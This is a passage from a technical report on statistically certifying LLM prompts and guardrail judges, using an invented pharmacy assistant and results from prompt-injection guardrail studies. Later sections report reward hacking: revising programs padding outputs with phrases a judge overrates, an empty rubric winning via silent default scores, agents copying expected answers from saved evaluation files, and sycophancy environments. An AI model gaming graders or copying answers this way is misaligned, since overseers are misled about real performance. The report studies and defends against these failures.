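| 4 | 2 | 250 | 500 |

By the end, each of the two finalists has been tested on 425 questions, compared with 100 under equal testing. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) describes a method for improving the software and instructions around an AI agent. In each round, the method runs all remaining candidates on the same new batch. It also runs the version they would replace on every batch and never eliminates it. For the pharmacy, this requires another 425 answers, but it compares every variant directly with the current prompt.

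When unsafe answers are rare, mostly chance decides which variants survive the first round. A variant with a true unsafe rate of 5% has a 28% chance of giving no unsafe answers to 25 questions, while a better one at 3% has a 53% chance of giving at least one. The pharmacy could start with fewer variants and more questions, or fill the early rounds with questions that often cause trouble. *Forging More Tasks* does something similar by mixing randomly chosen validation tasks with training tasks on which the current version succeeded or failed. This mixture produces more failures to compare, but the resulting score no longer estimates how often ordinary customers get an unsafe answer, so the pharmacy still needs ordinary questions for the final test.

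### How much of a validation gain survives

Several recent studies scored the chosen prompts on the cases used for choosing and on held-out cases. The table shows some of their results.

| Study | Cases used for choosing | Gain on those cases | Gain on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra and Mahmud, average of 17 edited prompts | 14 to 32 | 7.9 points | 5.2 points |
| Lumer and colleagues, main run | 24 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
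| Ji, rewritten skeptic | 24 | 4.2 points | 5.8 points |
| Ji, rewritten domain expert | 24 | 4.2 points | −2.5 points |
| *The Winner's Curse*, GEPA from a strong prompt | 16 | 25.0 points | 1.6 points |
| *The Winner's Curse*, GEPA from a strong prompt | 256 | 3.0 points | 0.8 points |

In Mitra and Mahmud's study, GPT-5 rewrote prompts for two smaller OpenAI models, and about two thirds of the average validation gain carried over to the test. Twelve of the 17 edited prompts improved on validation. Of those, nine also improved on the test and three did worse by one case each. GPT-5 had also seen the validation cases as feedback, so the smaller test gain may reflect prompts fitted to those cases as well as lucky selection.

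Many individual answers changed in ways the averages don't show. On the hearsay task, one prompt raised GPT-4.1 Mini's validation accuracy from 76% to 96%. On the 49 test cases, it fixed seven answers and broke six, a net gain of one. In five of the nine combinations of task and model, the number of test answers that changed was at least five times the net change. A developer who looked only at total accuracy would miss most of the new failures.

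Lumer and colleagues used GEPA, the reflective method described earlier, to rewrite the prompts of an agent built on GPT-5.4. LLM judges scored its reports from 0 to 1, mainly on whether the cited sources supported the claims. The rewritten prompts raised the score by 0.202 on 24 validation tasks but by only 0.079 on 500 test tasks. Of two further runs with different random seeds, one gained 0.290 on validation and 0.130 on the test, and the other gained 0.147 and 0.112. Test scores improved in all three runs, but the size of the validation gain was a poor predictor of the size of the test gain.

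They concluded that the gap came mainly from choosing the best of several candidates on a small set with a noisy judge. Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers, which could also have caused the gap. But when they tested the prompt on those exact questions, it gained only 0.090, about the same as on new topics. They did not test whether a larger validation set would close the gap, but the results in *The Winner's Curse* suggest that it would help.

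Ji's case shows that 24 examples can fail to separate a better prompt from a worse one. Both rewritten prompts scored 16 out of 24, one more than the starting prompt. On 120 held-out claims, one scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%, compared with 53.3% for the starting prompt. A developer who broke the tie at random would therefore have had an even chance of making the panel worse. Ji counted abstentions as errors, and all seven errors that the better prompt fixed were claims on which the panel had abstained under the starting prompt. Much as with the refusal rates discussed earlier, the prompt changed how readily the panel committed to a verdict.

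*The Winner's Curse* varied the size of the selection set. When small Qwen models improved their own instructions in a loop, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 cases, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. Larger sets led to better prompts on TREC, a question-classification task, but not on school mathematics. With GEPA, larger sets made the reported gain more accurate but did not make the chosen prompt detectably better, partly because scoring each candidate on more cases left less budget for finding new ones.

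The last two rows of the table are closest to the pharmacy's situation, since its current prompt already gives safe answers to 95% of questions. When GEPA started from its own best TREC prompt, there was little left to gain, but the improvement measured on 16 cases was still 25 points. When it started from a weak prompt on the same task, the gain measured on 16 cases was 38.8 points, while the real gain was 19.2.

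Nearly all these results are about accuracy or citation quality. The exception is the privacy task from the GEPA tests, which Mitra and Mahmud also ran. They counted an answer as correct if its combined score for quality and privacy was high enough. GPT-4.1 Mini gained 23.3 points on validation and 26.3 on the test, with ten of 38 test cases fixed and none broken. GPT-4o-mini gained 13.3 points on validation and 10.5 on the test, but with seven test cases fixed and three broken, the test gain could easily be luck ($p = 0.34$). These two runs on 38 requests are some evidence that validation gains can carry over to the test on a task related to safety.

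Selection bias works the same way for any score, but the fraction of a gain that survives depends on how much the variants really differ and how noisy their scores are. For the pharmacy, with a few unsafe answers per hundred, two thirds would be an optimistic guess for that fraction.

### What the choosing step contributes

Scoring variants before adopting one could help by blocking edits that make the prompt worse, or by giving the developer several chances to find a good one. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tried to separate these effects on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 40 runs, each new prompt automatically replaced the old one. In the other runs, the program wrote between one and five variants per round and adopted the best only if it beat the old prompt on validation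 cases, with 15 runs for each number of variants.

With one variant per round, validation can only block bad edits, and the final prompts were not significantly better than those produced without validation ($p = 0.44$). With five variants per round, the final prompts were significantly better than those produced without validation ($p = 0.0014$). In this configuration, validation seems to have helped mainly by letting the program try more candidates.

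This is an accuracy result for one task and one model, and 15 runs could reliably detect only a large effect. Melcer and colleagues also note that bad edits may matter more in other configurations. Many edits are worth blocking, since in *The Winner's Curse* only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first improved on the prompt they started from. For safety, blocking a bad edit may be worth more than finding a slightly better prompt, because the current prompt is already in use and its faults are partly known.

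Trying more variants also makes the winning score less reliable. The multiplier $\kappa_K$ is zero for one variant, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for 20. A wider search can therefore find a better prompt whose score is also more inflated, so the pharmacy needs the final test to estimate how much of the gain is real.

A developer might adopt a new prompt only when it passes a statistical test. *PACE* (2026) proposes one that does not need a fixed number of cases. The test starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on each case where the two prompts differ. A fix multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a break halves it, and the new prompt replaces the old one if the stake reaches 20. Eight fixes in a row are enough. The pharmacy's 12 fixes and three breaks would leave a stake of 16.2, although the stake could have passed 20 earlier if the breaks came late. For each candidate that is no better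 than the old prompt, the test keeps the chance of adoption below 5%, but it does not limit the chance of a mistake over a run with many candidates.

Strict tests can also lead to worse final prompts. *The Winner's Curse* compared several acceptance rules with simply keeping any prompt that scored higher, and none led to better final prompts over complete runs. On TREC, requiring a significant McNemar result lowered the final gain by 7.4 points for one model and 12.3 for another, because the test also rejected real improvements. The pharmacy can be lenient while searching, since a mediocre variant in the pool harms nobody. It should reserve the strict paired test for deciding whether to replace the current prompt, the only decision that affects customers.

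## Choosing a prompt under a limit on missed violations

The paired test shows whether a new prompt is better than the current one, but the better prompt can still be too dangerous to use. The pharmacy also has to decide how many unsafe answers it will accept, and a single score that combines safety and utility hides that decision.

### How an average trades safety for usefulness

Suppose that the invented pharmacy tests two variants on 1,000 answerable dosing questions and a pharmacist grades every answer.

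| | Correct and usable | Needless referral | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 880 | 110 | 10 |
| Variant B | 920 | 40 | 40 |

If each correct and usable answer earns a point, B beats A by 920 to 880, even though B gives 40 unsafe answers and A gives 10. Subtracting a point for each unsafe answer still leaves B ahead, by 880 to 870. A two-point penalty puts A ahead of B, but a third variant with 950 usable answers and 25 unsafe ones would beat both. With any fixed penalty, enough small improvements can make up for a dangerous answer.

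The alternative is to set a limit on violations first and compare utility only among the prompts that meet it:

$$\max_p\; U(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(p) \le \alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the limit, $U(p)$ is utility as before, and for the pharmacy's system prompt, $R(p)$ is the share of unsafe answers. If the rates from these counts were the true rates, only variant A would meet a limit of 1.5%. The pharmacy doesn't know the true rates, so it needs an upper bound on each one.

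### What zero failures prove

Suppose a variant gives no unsafe answers to $n$ randomly chosen questions. If its true unsafe rate were $\theta$, the chance of this would be $(1-\theta)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 100 questions the bound is about 3%, provided the pharmacy chose the prompt before the test. If it tests 20 variants and then picks one with no failures, the Bonferroni correction replaces 0.05 with 0.05/20, which raises the bound to 5.8%. The table shows how many questions a variant must answer without failure to support different limits.

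| Limit on unsafe answers | One prompt fixed in advance | Any of 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to work out which claims existing safety tests can support. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for a 1% limit but far too small for rarer harms. A model that fails 0.1% of the time is 0.77 times as likely to produce a clean result on 520 requests as one that fails 0.05% of the time, so a clean result hardly helps to tell them apart.

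A prompt must also be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A prompt with a true unsafe rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of answering 299 questions without a failure, and a 5% chance of answering 597 without one. If the pharmacy uses 473 questions, it can allow one failure, which raises the 22% chance for a single prompt to 32%.

Only relevant cases count towards these totals. If the pharmacy wants to limit the rate of unsafe answers on questions about whether a dose is allowed, and 30 of its 100 test questions are of this kind, finding no unsafe answers among those 30 gives an upper bound of 9.5% on that rate. Near-copies of one question don't count as separate cases.

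The bound applies to an average over questions and gives little information about any particular one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found questions for which harmful outputs appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. One safe answer to such a question is almost no evidence of how the model will answer the next thousand people who ask it.

### From Learn then Test to Prompt Risk Control

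*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of bound into a general method for choosing a trained model's settings, such as the score above which an image classifier reports an object.

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the test data.
2. For each one, test the hypothesis that its risk is above the limit.
3. Correct for the number of candidates, and certify those for which the data reject the hypothesis.
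4. Choose any certified candidate, or none if the list is empty.

The correction in step 3 limits the chance of certifying any unsafe candidate to 5%. Without it, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of certifying at least one unsafe candidate, by the formula in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). Because the 5% limit covers the whole certified list, the developer can use the same data to choose the certified candidate with the highest utility.

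The earlier variant gave 11 unsafe answers to 400 questions. If its true unsafe rate were 5%, it would give 11 or fewer only 1.9% of the time, so the pharmacy could certify it under a 5% limit if it were the only candidate. With 20 candidates, the correction requires that probability to be 0.25% or less, so the variant fails.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing, a correction that can require fewer answers. The developer orders the candidates in advance, tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first one that fails. The pharmacy could use its writing cases to put the variants it expects to be safest at the top. If it guesses well, these variants need 299 clean answers each instead of 597, but if the first one fails, the pharmacy certifies nothing. When every answer costs money, the developer can use an adaptive version described in *Statistically Valid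 Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), which runs more trials on promising candidates and stops once it has certified enough of them.

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) applied the method to prompts in *Prompt Risk Control*. In one experiment, they tested 20 candidate prompts for a chatbot built on Flan-T5-XXL, now a very old model. They required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of the chatbot's responses would score no higher than 0.05 for toxicity, and checked this on 3,500 queries. Among the prompts that passed, they chose the one that a reward model rated most helpful.

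The most helpful prompt overall exceeded the limit on held-out queries, while the chosen prompt stayed within it, even though their wording was almost the same. The most helpful prompt told the chatbot to "provide accurate information, share wisdom, and be friendly", and the chosen one told it to focus on "spreading positivity, sharing knowledge, and being kind". When a user asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the chatbot suggested a bomb under the most helpful prompt and refused under the chosen one.

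A limit of this form ignores the worst 7.5% of responses. The pharmacy's current prompt would meet a similar rule even though 5% of its answers are unsafe. Zollo and colleagues also bound the average loss among the worst responses, which would reveal unsafe answers like these. Because the pharmacy's answers are either safe or unsafe, a direct limit on the unsafe rate is simpler.

### CPS certifies a fixed pool

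Jawad and colleagues apply the same idea to the prompts of an LLM judge that serves as a guardrail, blocking or allowing each message. Developers can usually make a classifier stricter by moving a score threshold, but this guardrail gives no score, so they can only adjust the wording of its prompt.

The training set contains 20% of the labelled cases, the certification set 60% and the final test set 20%. The paper's simpler procedure, CPS (certified prompt search), has four steps.

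1. Draw 20 random samples from the training set, and run GEPA on each to write one prompt. This fixes a pool of 20.
2. Run every prompt on the attacks in the certification set, and calculate an upper bound on its missed-attack rate. The permitted error of 10% is split among the 20 prompts, so each bound uses 0.5%.
3. Certify the prompts whose bounds are no higher than the limit.
4. Return the certified prompt that allows the most harmless messages in the certification set, or nothing if no prompt qualifies.

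The bound in step 2 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the zero-failure calculation to any number of failures. If the guardrail misses $k$ of $m$ attacks, the bound is the miss rate at which the chance of $k$ or fewer misses falls to 0.5%. On a small set, the observed miss rate must be well below the limit. One dataset has 149 attacks for certification, and a prompt can miss at most five of these (3.4%) to meet a 10% limit. In another dataset, with 903 attacks, it can miss up to 67 (7.4%).

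### Why ordinary reuse breaks the guarantee

If CPS certifies nothing, a developer will want to look at the failures, write better prompts and test them on the same cases. Suppose the pharmacy tests its system prompt on 597 questions and finds six unsafe answers. The developer adds six narrow patches, one for each, and the new prompt passes all 597. The formula would put its unsafe rate below 1%, even after correcting for 20 prompts. But the developer wrote the prompt to pass these questions, so the result is weak evidence of how often it will give future customers unsafe answers.

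Reporting only scores and hiding the individual cases doesn't remove the problem. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using artificial data with random labels, so that no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. Their simulated analyst looked for variables that seemed to predict the label in the training data, kept those with a similar correlation in a holdout set of 10,000 cases, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier was more than 63% accurate on the holdout set, because each check had revealed a little about the chance patterns in that set and the analyst had built the classifier from those patterns.

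A developer can correct for limited feedback from earlier checks by making the next test stricter. Suppose each check reveals only whether a prompt passed. Ten checks can produce 1,024 sequences of passes and failures, and each sequence leads to one next prompt. The developer could in principle have written down all 1,024 prompts before seeing any results, so a correction for 1,024 candidates makes the next test valid. If at most one of the ten checks fails, there are 11 possible sequences, and the correction is much smaller. Dwork and colleagues used this counting argument to design holdout sets that a developer can query many times as long as few checks fail.

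The simple alternative is to use new cases in every round. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, note that this is wasteful because the data needed grow in proportion to the number of rounds. But they also found that earlier methods for reusing a holdout set often did worse in practice. Their own method, Guess and Check, makes an estimate from one part of the data and uses the protected part mainly to confirm it. This method did better than using new cases each round, even on modest samples.

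*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) suggests that reusing validation cases often does less damage in practice than worst-case theory allows, because the strategies that succeed tend to be simple. But when the AI agents in the study could see individual validation cases and were told to maximise the score aggressively, they found strategies that did not work without those cases.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, compared several ways of reusing one evaluation set while a model revised a machine-learning classification program over 200 rounds. Under other selection methods, up to 20.7% of the adopted changes were not real improvements. Their own method reported only which change, if any, it had adopted, and corrected for every possible history of such decisions. It adopted no false improvements, and the final programs were within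 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. The evaluation sets had thousands of cases, so a prompt search with a few hundred would have more trouble detecting real gains.

Wahi hides the test cases from the models that write the revisions and extracts only the pass rate after each round. That limits leakage, but most of the holdout sets had only four to eight cases. Even if all eight cases passed, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 31%.

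Some bounds need no protected set. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) derives one that is tighter when a language model assigns the prompt's wording a higher probability. The paper's best bound on the error of a hate-speech prompt was 46.8%, while the prompt's measured test error was 11.2%, so the bound is too loose to enforce a strict limit.

### CRISP lets results guide new prompts

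Jawad and colleagues' other procedure, CRISP, uses Guess and Check to keep writing prompts after certification begins. It starts from one plain prompt and runs for up to 20 rounds.

1. Take the certified prompt that allows the most harmless training messages. Show a language model up to three harmless messages that it wrongly blocks and three attacks that it correctly blocks, and ask for a version that allows the harmless ones.
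2. Take the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest training attacks. Show the model up to three missed attacks and three harmless messages that it correctly allows, and ask for a version that blocks the attacks.
3. For each new prompt, calculate an upper bound on the missed-attack rate from the training set. If this is above the limit, reject the prompt without touching the protected attacks.
4. Otherwise, calculate the same bound from the protected attacks. If the training bound is the higher of the two, certify the prompt on the training bound. The search learns only that the check succeeded.
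5. If the training bound is not higher, release a rounded version of the protected result plus a safety margin, and count a failed check. The prompt is certified only if this figure is within the limit.
6. After the last round, return the certified prompt that allows the most protected harmless messages. No earlier step has used these messages, so they still give a fair comparison.

When step 1 or step 2 has no prompt to start from, CRISP skips it. Each check also uses a stricter confidence level than the one before. After $i$ checks, of which $f$ failed, the permitted error for the next bound is

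$$\beta = \frac{0.10 \; c_i \, c_f}{\nu}, \qquad c_j = \frac{6}{\pi^2 (j+1)^2},$$

where $\nu$ counts the ways the failures could have fallen among the checks and the rounded values they could have released. Added up over every possible history, these errors come to no more than 10%. The first check gets 3.7%. If no check has failed, the third gets 0.41%, which is already stricter than the 0.5% that CPS gives each prompt, and the tenth gets 0.037%.

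This can end the useful part of a search early. The smaller of the two prompt-injection datasets has only 58 attacks in its training set. After four checks, even a prompt that misses none of them has a training bound of 10.6%, so CRISP cannot certify any more prompts under a 10% limit.

### Results on four datasets

Two of the datasets test for prompt injection, which is text meant to override a model's instructions. BIPIA hides this text in documents, and Deepset contains direct attempts by users. The other two test whether a guardrail catches assistant replies that leak a confidential system prompt or disclose private information. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini judged the prompt injection examples, and only GPT-5.4-mini judged the replies.

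The table shows the final test results for prompt injection. Each cell gives the share of attacks missed, followed by the share of harmless messages allowed.

| Judge and dataset | Limit | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, BIPIA | 10% | 6%, 84% | 2%, 58% |
| | 20% | 12%, 86% | 11%, 86% |
| | 30% | 25%, 88% | 20%, 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Deepset | 10% | None certified | 2%, 83% |
| | 20% | 5%, 97% | 13%, 95% |
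| | 30% | 16%, 96% | 11%, 96% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, BIPIA | 10% | None certified | 1%, 78% |
| | 20% | None certified | 14%, 85% |
| | 30% | 17%, 86% | 18%, 89% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Deepset | 10% | None certified | 4%, 94% |
| | 20% | 9%, 99% | 5%, 99% |
| | 30% | 15%, 100% | 9%, 100% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit. CPS certified nothing in four of the 12 settings, three of them at the 10% limit, while CRISP always found a prompt. Ordinary optimisation for average accuracy did not control the rate of missed violations. With GPT-5.4-mini on BIPIA, GEPA's prompt missed 40% of attacks, about the same as the plain starting prompt's 38%.

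Strict limits reduce utility, and CRISP can reduce it further. With GPT-4o-mini on BIPIA, tightening the limit from 20% to 10% cut the share of harmless messages that CRISP's prompt allowed from 86% to 58%. CPS met the same 10% limit while allowing 84%, so CRISP missed a better prompt. A developer could reasonably try CPS first and use CRISP only if no prompt in the pool meets the limit, but the second attempt would need either new certification cases or a correction that covers both attempts.

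On the reply datasets, where the limit was 30%, the certified prompts also stayed within it but were not clearly better than uncertified ones. For leaked system prompts, CRISP's prompt missed 8% of violations and allowed 60% of harmless replies, while MIPROv2's missed 6% and allowed 65%. Certification doesn't improve a prompt, but it gives assurance before the final test that the prompt will meet the limit.

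A result from a single split of the data could be due to chance, so Jawad and colleagues repeated CRISP on 50 new splits of BIPIA with GPT-4o-mini. CRISP certified a prompt on 49 splits at the 20% limit and on all 50 at the 30% limit. None of these prompts exceeded its limit in the final test, although the method permits an error in up to one run in ten. The average missed-attack rates were 9% and 15%, about half the limits, which suggests that the bounds are quite conservative.

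### A guardrail's prompt is not the assistant's prompt

These certificates limit how many attacks or bad replies get past a guardrail, but not how often the assistant behind it writes something unsafe. In the pharmacy's case, the certified prompt would be the validator's instructions. If 5% of the assistant's answers are unsafe and the validator misses at most 10% of those, at most 0.5% of all answers are both unsafe and passed. If a new system prompt raised the unsafe share to 8%, that figure could rise to 0.8% with the same validator, or higher if the validator missed a larger share of the new unsafe answers.

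In principle, one could certify the assistant's own prompt, as Zollo and colleagues did, but this takes more labelling than certifying a guardrail's prompt. A guardrail classifies existing messages, so a pharmacist can label each message once and reuse the labels for every prompt. Each variant of an assistant's prompt produces new answers that need their own grading. Testing 20 variants on 597 questions each would mean grading 11,940 answers, which would take about 199 hours at a minute each.

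The pharmacy can avoid most of this by using its other cases to choose one finalist, then certifying only that prompt on new cases. For a 1% limit, it would need to grade 299 answers, which takes about five hours. But if the finalist still gives unsafe answers to 3% or 4% of questions, it will almost certainly fail. The pharmacy would then have to improve the prompt, send more questions to a pharmacist or accept a looser limit. Keeping the current prompt would not meet the 1% limit either, because its unsafe rate is 5%.

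### What the certificate assumes

A certificate bounds only the rate of violations that the grader labels, so the true rate can exceed the bound if the grader misses some. If the pharmacy used its validator as the grader and had a pharmacist check only the flagged answers, a validator that caught half of a variant's unsafe answers would make a certified bound of 1% correspond to a true bound of about 2%.

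**Certification assumes that future cases resemble the certification cases.** Suppose that a certified prompt gives unsafe answers to 0.5% of paracetamol questions and 5.5% of ibuprofen questions, and that 10% of questions are about ibuprofen and the rest are about paracetamol. The overall rate of unsafe answers is 1%. If ibuprofen's share rises to 30%, the overall rate doubles to 2%, even though the prompt hasn't changed.

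Zollo and colleagues offer a partial remedy for developers who have ungraded examples of the new queries. They select graded cases so that the mix resembles the new queries, then add a margin for the uncertainty in that selection. They tested this on a shift from ordinary queries to deliberately harmful ones. The uncorrected bound on median toxicity, 0.00078, failed because the measured value was slightly higher, at 0.00083. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but it was almost 19 times the measured value. The method also assumes that the right response to a given query stays the same, so it would not cover a change to the dosing label.

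The certificate applies only to the combination of prompt and model that was tested. A provider's update or a different temperature can change how the model follows the same prompt. The pharmacy should fix the model version where the provider allows it, and test again on new cases when the version changes.

The bound covers only one attempt per case, drawn from the same mix as before, so it doesn't account for an opponent who adapts. An attacker can keep rewording a message until one version gets through, and so can a customer who wants to hear that another dose is fine. Jawad and colleagues tested this with 30 BIPIA attacks and up to 100 reworded versions of each, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At least one version got past GEPA's prompt for 80% of the attacks, and past CRISP's prompt with the 10% limit for no more than 7%.

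That is a large difference, but 7% means two failures in 30 attacks, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. CRISP's prompt for this judge and limit also blocked 42% of harmless texts in the main test, so some of its resistance to attacks probably came from blocking so many texts.

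## When prompts improve the score by exploiting the validator

The certificates above hold only if the grader labels answers correctly, and the calculations for ranking 20 variants assumed a perfect validator. A real validator makes some mistakes consistently, and a variant can rank first by making the assistant write in a way that triggers them. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure, or while making that worse.

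### Luck and bias in the same score

Let $Q$ be a variant's true quality and $\varepsilon$ the error in its validation score, so that the score is $S = Q + \varepsilon$. Suppose that $Q$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed across variants. The expected fraction of a high scorer's lead over the average that reflects true quality is then $\mathrm{Var}(Q)/(\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon))$. This is the same fraction as in the winner's-curse formula, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives it for learned scorers. If quality and error have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a variant that scores four points above the average is on average only two points better. The score alone is not enough to tell whether a high value came from good answers or from error in the variant's favor.

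The winner's-curse formula accounted for luck, which shrinks as the pharmacy adds questions. The validator's bias for or against a particular variant comes from how that variant makes the assistant write, so adding questions doesn't reduce it. Suppose that the invented pharmacy's variants have true unsafe rates with a standard deviation of one point, that the bias varies by the same amount, and that luck on 100 questions adds 1.4 points. About 25% of the winner's lead is then real. That share rises to 46% with 1,000 questions and 49.5% with 10,000, but it never exceeds 50%, however many questions the pharmacy adds. A bias this large is plausible because a one-point change in the validator's specificity moves the flag rate by about as much as a one-point change in the true unsafe rate. Only differences in bias between variants matter, since an error that is the same for every variant leaves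 the ranking unchanged.

Bias can also be much larger for one variant than for the rest. Suppose one variant tells the assistant to end every answer with "I have checked this against the product label", and the validator rarely flags answers containing that sentence. The variant gives unsafe answers to 6% of questions, compared with 5% for the current prompt. But the validator catches only 20% of the variant's unsafe answers and passes 99% of its safe ones, so it flags 2.1% of the variant's answers, compared with 9.25% of the current prompt's.

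A larger test, or a held-out test scored by the same validator, would only measure that 2.1% more precisely. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that new inputs can reveal that a prompt has memorised old cases, but can miss a shortcut that works on the judge everywhere. Having a pharmacist confirm every flag corrects for differences in specificity, but not for unsafe answers the validator misses. The pharmacist would confirm 1.2 unsafe answers per hundred for this variant and 4.5 for the current prompt, because the validator never flags most of the variant's unsafe answers.

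### Why a wider search can find larger faults

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that as language models were optimised harder against a learned scorer, quality according to a more trusted "gold" scorer first rose and then fell. This contradicts the assumption that errors are always normal and independent of quality, under which a higher score would always predict a better prompt and searching more widely would do no harm on average.

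*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes two effects that could be involved, both named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In regressional Goodhart, the winner's score is partly noise, as in the formula above. In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches cases unlike those where the score tracked quality. For example, a scorer may learn to reward length because longer answers are better within the ordinary range. The search may then produce answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

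How much damage this does depends on how common very large errors are. In the model of *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors only slowly weaken the link between score and goal as the score rises, but if extreme errors are common enough, higher scores can go with worse results. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error is independent of the goal. The nature of the effect stays the same when extreme errors are rare, but the paper gives an example in which common extreme errors lead to over-optimisation. An LLM judge that overrates outputs containing a particular phrase probably belongs in the dangerous category, since most wordings barely affect its verdicts and a few affect them enormously.

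Wahi's paper gives an invented example of a system with five possible outputs. The scorer rates the three common outputs about right but overrates the two rare ones. One rare output appears 3.5% of the time and scores 0.92, although its true quality is 0.40. The other appears 0.5% of the time and scores a perfect 1.00, although its true quality is 0.10. The system draws several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Wahi's formula gives the following results for different numbers of candidates.

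| Candidates | Average score | Average true quality | Chance of keeping the worst overrated output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 99% |

A short search more than doubles the true quality of the selected prompt. With 100 candidates, the selected prompt is slightly worse than a random choice, even though the validation score is still rising. The same calculation would apply to five kinds of prompt. A program that writes each prompt using feedback on earlier ones could find the validator's flaw sooner than independent sampling, because when a phrase raises the score slightly, the program can try similar phrases.

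Real searches often end this way when the score takes little compute. An earlier study reprinted in the appendix of *SpecBench* (2026) looked at AI agents that repeatedly rewrote code to raise a test score. On KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics chips, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the score without improving the real task. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8%. These rates are for code and may not apply to prompts.

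### Failures in a working prompt-revision system

Wahi's field report, which also provided the judge-calibration results described earlier, records several such failures in automated prompt revision for contract review and code assessment. In one case, an LLM judge compared the system's explanation of each problem with a human reviewer's and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The revising program changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at identifying defects.

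Some of those explanations may have been right from the start, because the same kind of judge had also rejected correct reasoning that lacked a standard phrase. The two percentages, 23.1% and 80.0%, probably pool several suites or come from different numbers of cases. The suites that used this judge had at most 19 cases each. In a suite that small, 23.1% can only mean three passes out of 13, and no number of passes out of 13 gives 80.0%.

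Another failure came from error handling. A program was revising the instructions of a judge that rated code from one to five, and it replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote loose prose with no ratings, which the scoring software could not read, so the software silently entered a 3 for every rating. On average, these 3s were closer to the human ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the software selected the empty prompt. Wahi writes that a human audit caught this, but a table in the same report counts it among the automatic rejections, so it is unclear which safeguard worked. The pharmacy would have a similar problem if its software counted unreadable verdicts as passes, because a variant could then lower its flag rate by making the judge's verdicts unreadable.

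Wrong labels can do lasting damage even when the judge works properly. An import program in Wahi's system marked contract clauses as compliant whenever a piece of metadata was missing, even if the reviewer's comment said the opposite. One mislabeled agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses. The system correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm, so the revising program deleted the tax rules from the prompt. A more accurate judge would have made the same mistake.

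The most direct exploit did not depend on judge error. In early runs, some of the agents under test opened saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. One suite's score rose to 47 out of 47. Without the file tools and saved results, the score was 68.1%. Losing the tools may explain part of the gap, since in one run without them the agent timed out on four cases while trying to open a file.

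Wahi noticed these failures while doing other work, so the report cannot show how common each one is. All the models came from one company's family, most suites had fewer than 20 cases, each pass rate came from a single run, and outsiders cannot rerun the system. The strongest evidence of real improvement comes from a suite of 100 contracts, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases (nine more passes out of 81) and 10.5 points on the held-out cases (two more out of 19). The same kind of LLM judge scored both groups, so a shortcut that exploits the judge could explain both gains.

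### Reading the winning prompt

An exploit in a prompt is at least written in language people can read. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* tested how often this helps by running GEPA in three environments with deliberately flawed scores. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, took turns writing the prompts, and a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, followed the prompts.

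The first environment, Hinted MMLU, used multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test. Half of the questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a black square beside it, and the score rewarded choosing that answer. The true score rewarded the correct answer on every question.

In Targeted Sycophancy, users asked about delusional ideas, such as being followed by the same car everywhere. Notes from past conversations showed whether each user trusted AI blindly or checked its advice. The score rewarded agreeing with trusting users, but for sceptical users it rewarded things like offering a realistic explanation and showing empathy. The true score applied the sceptical users' standard to everyone.

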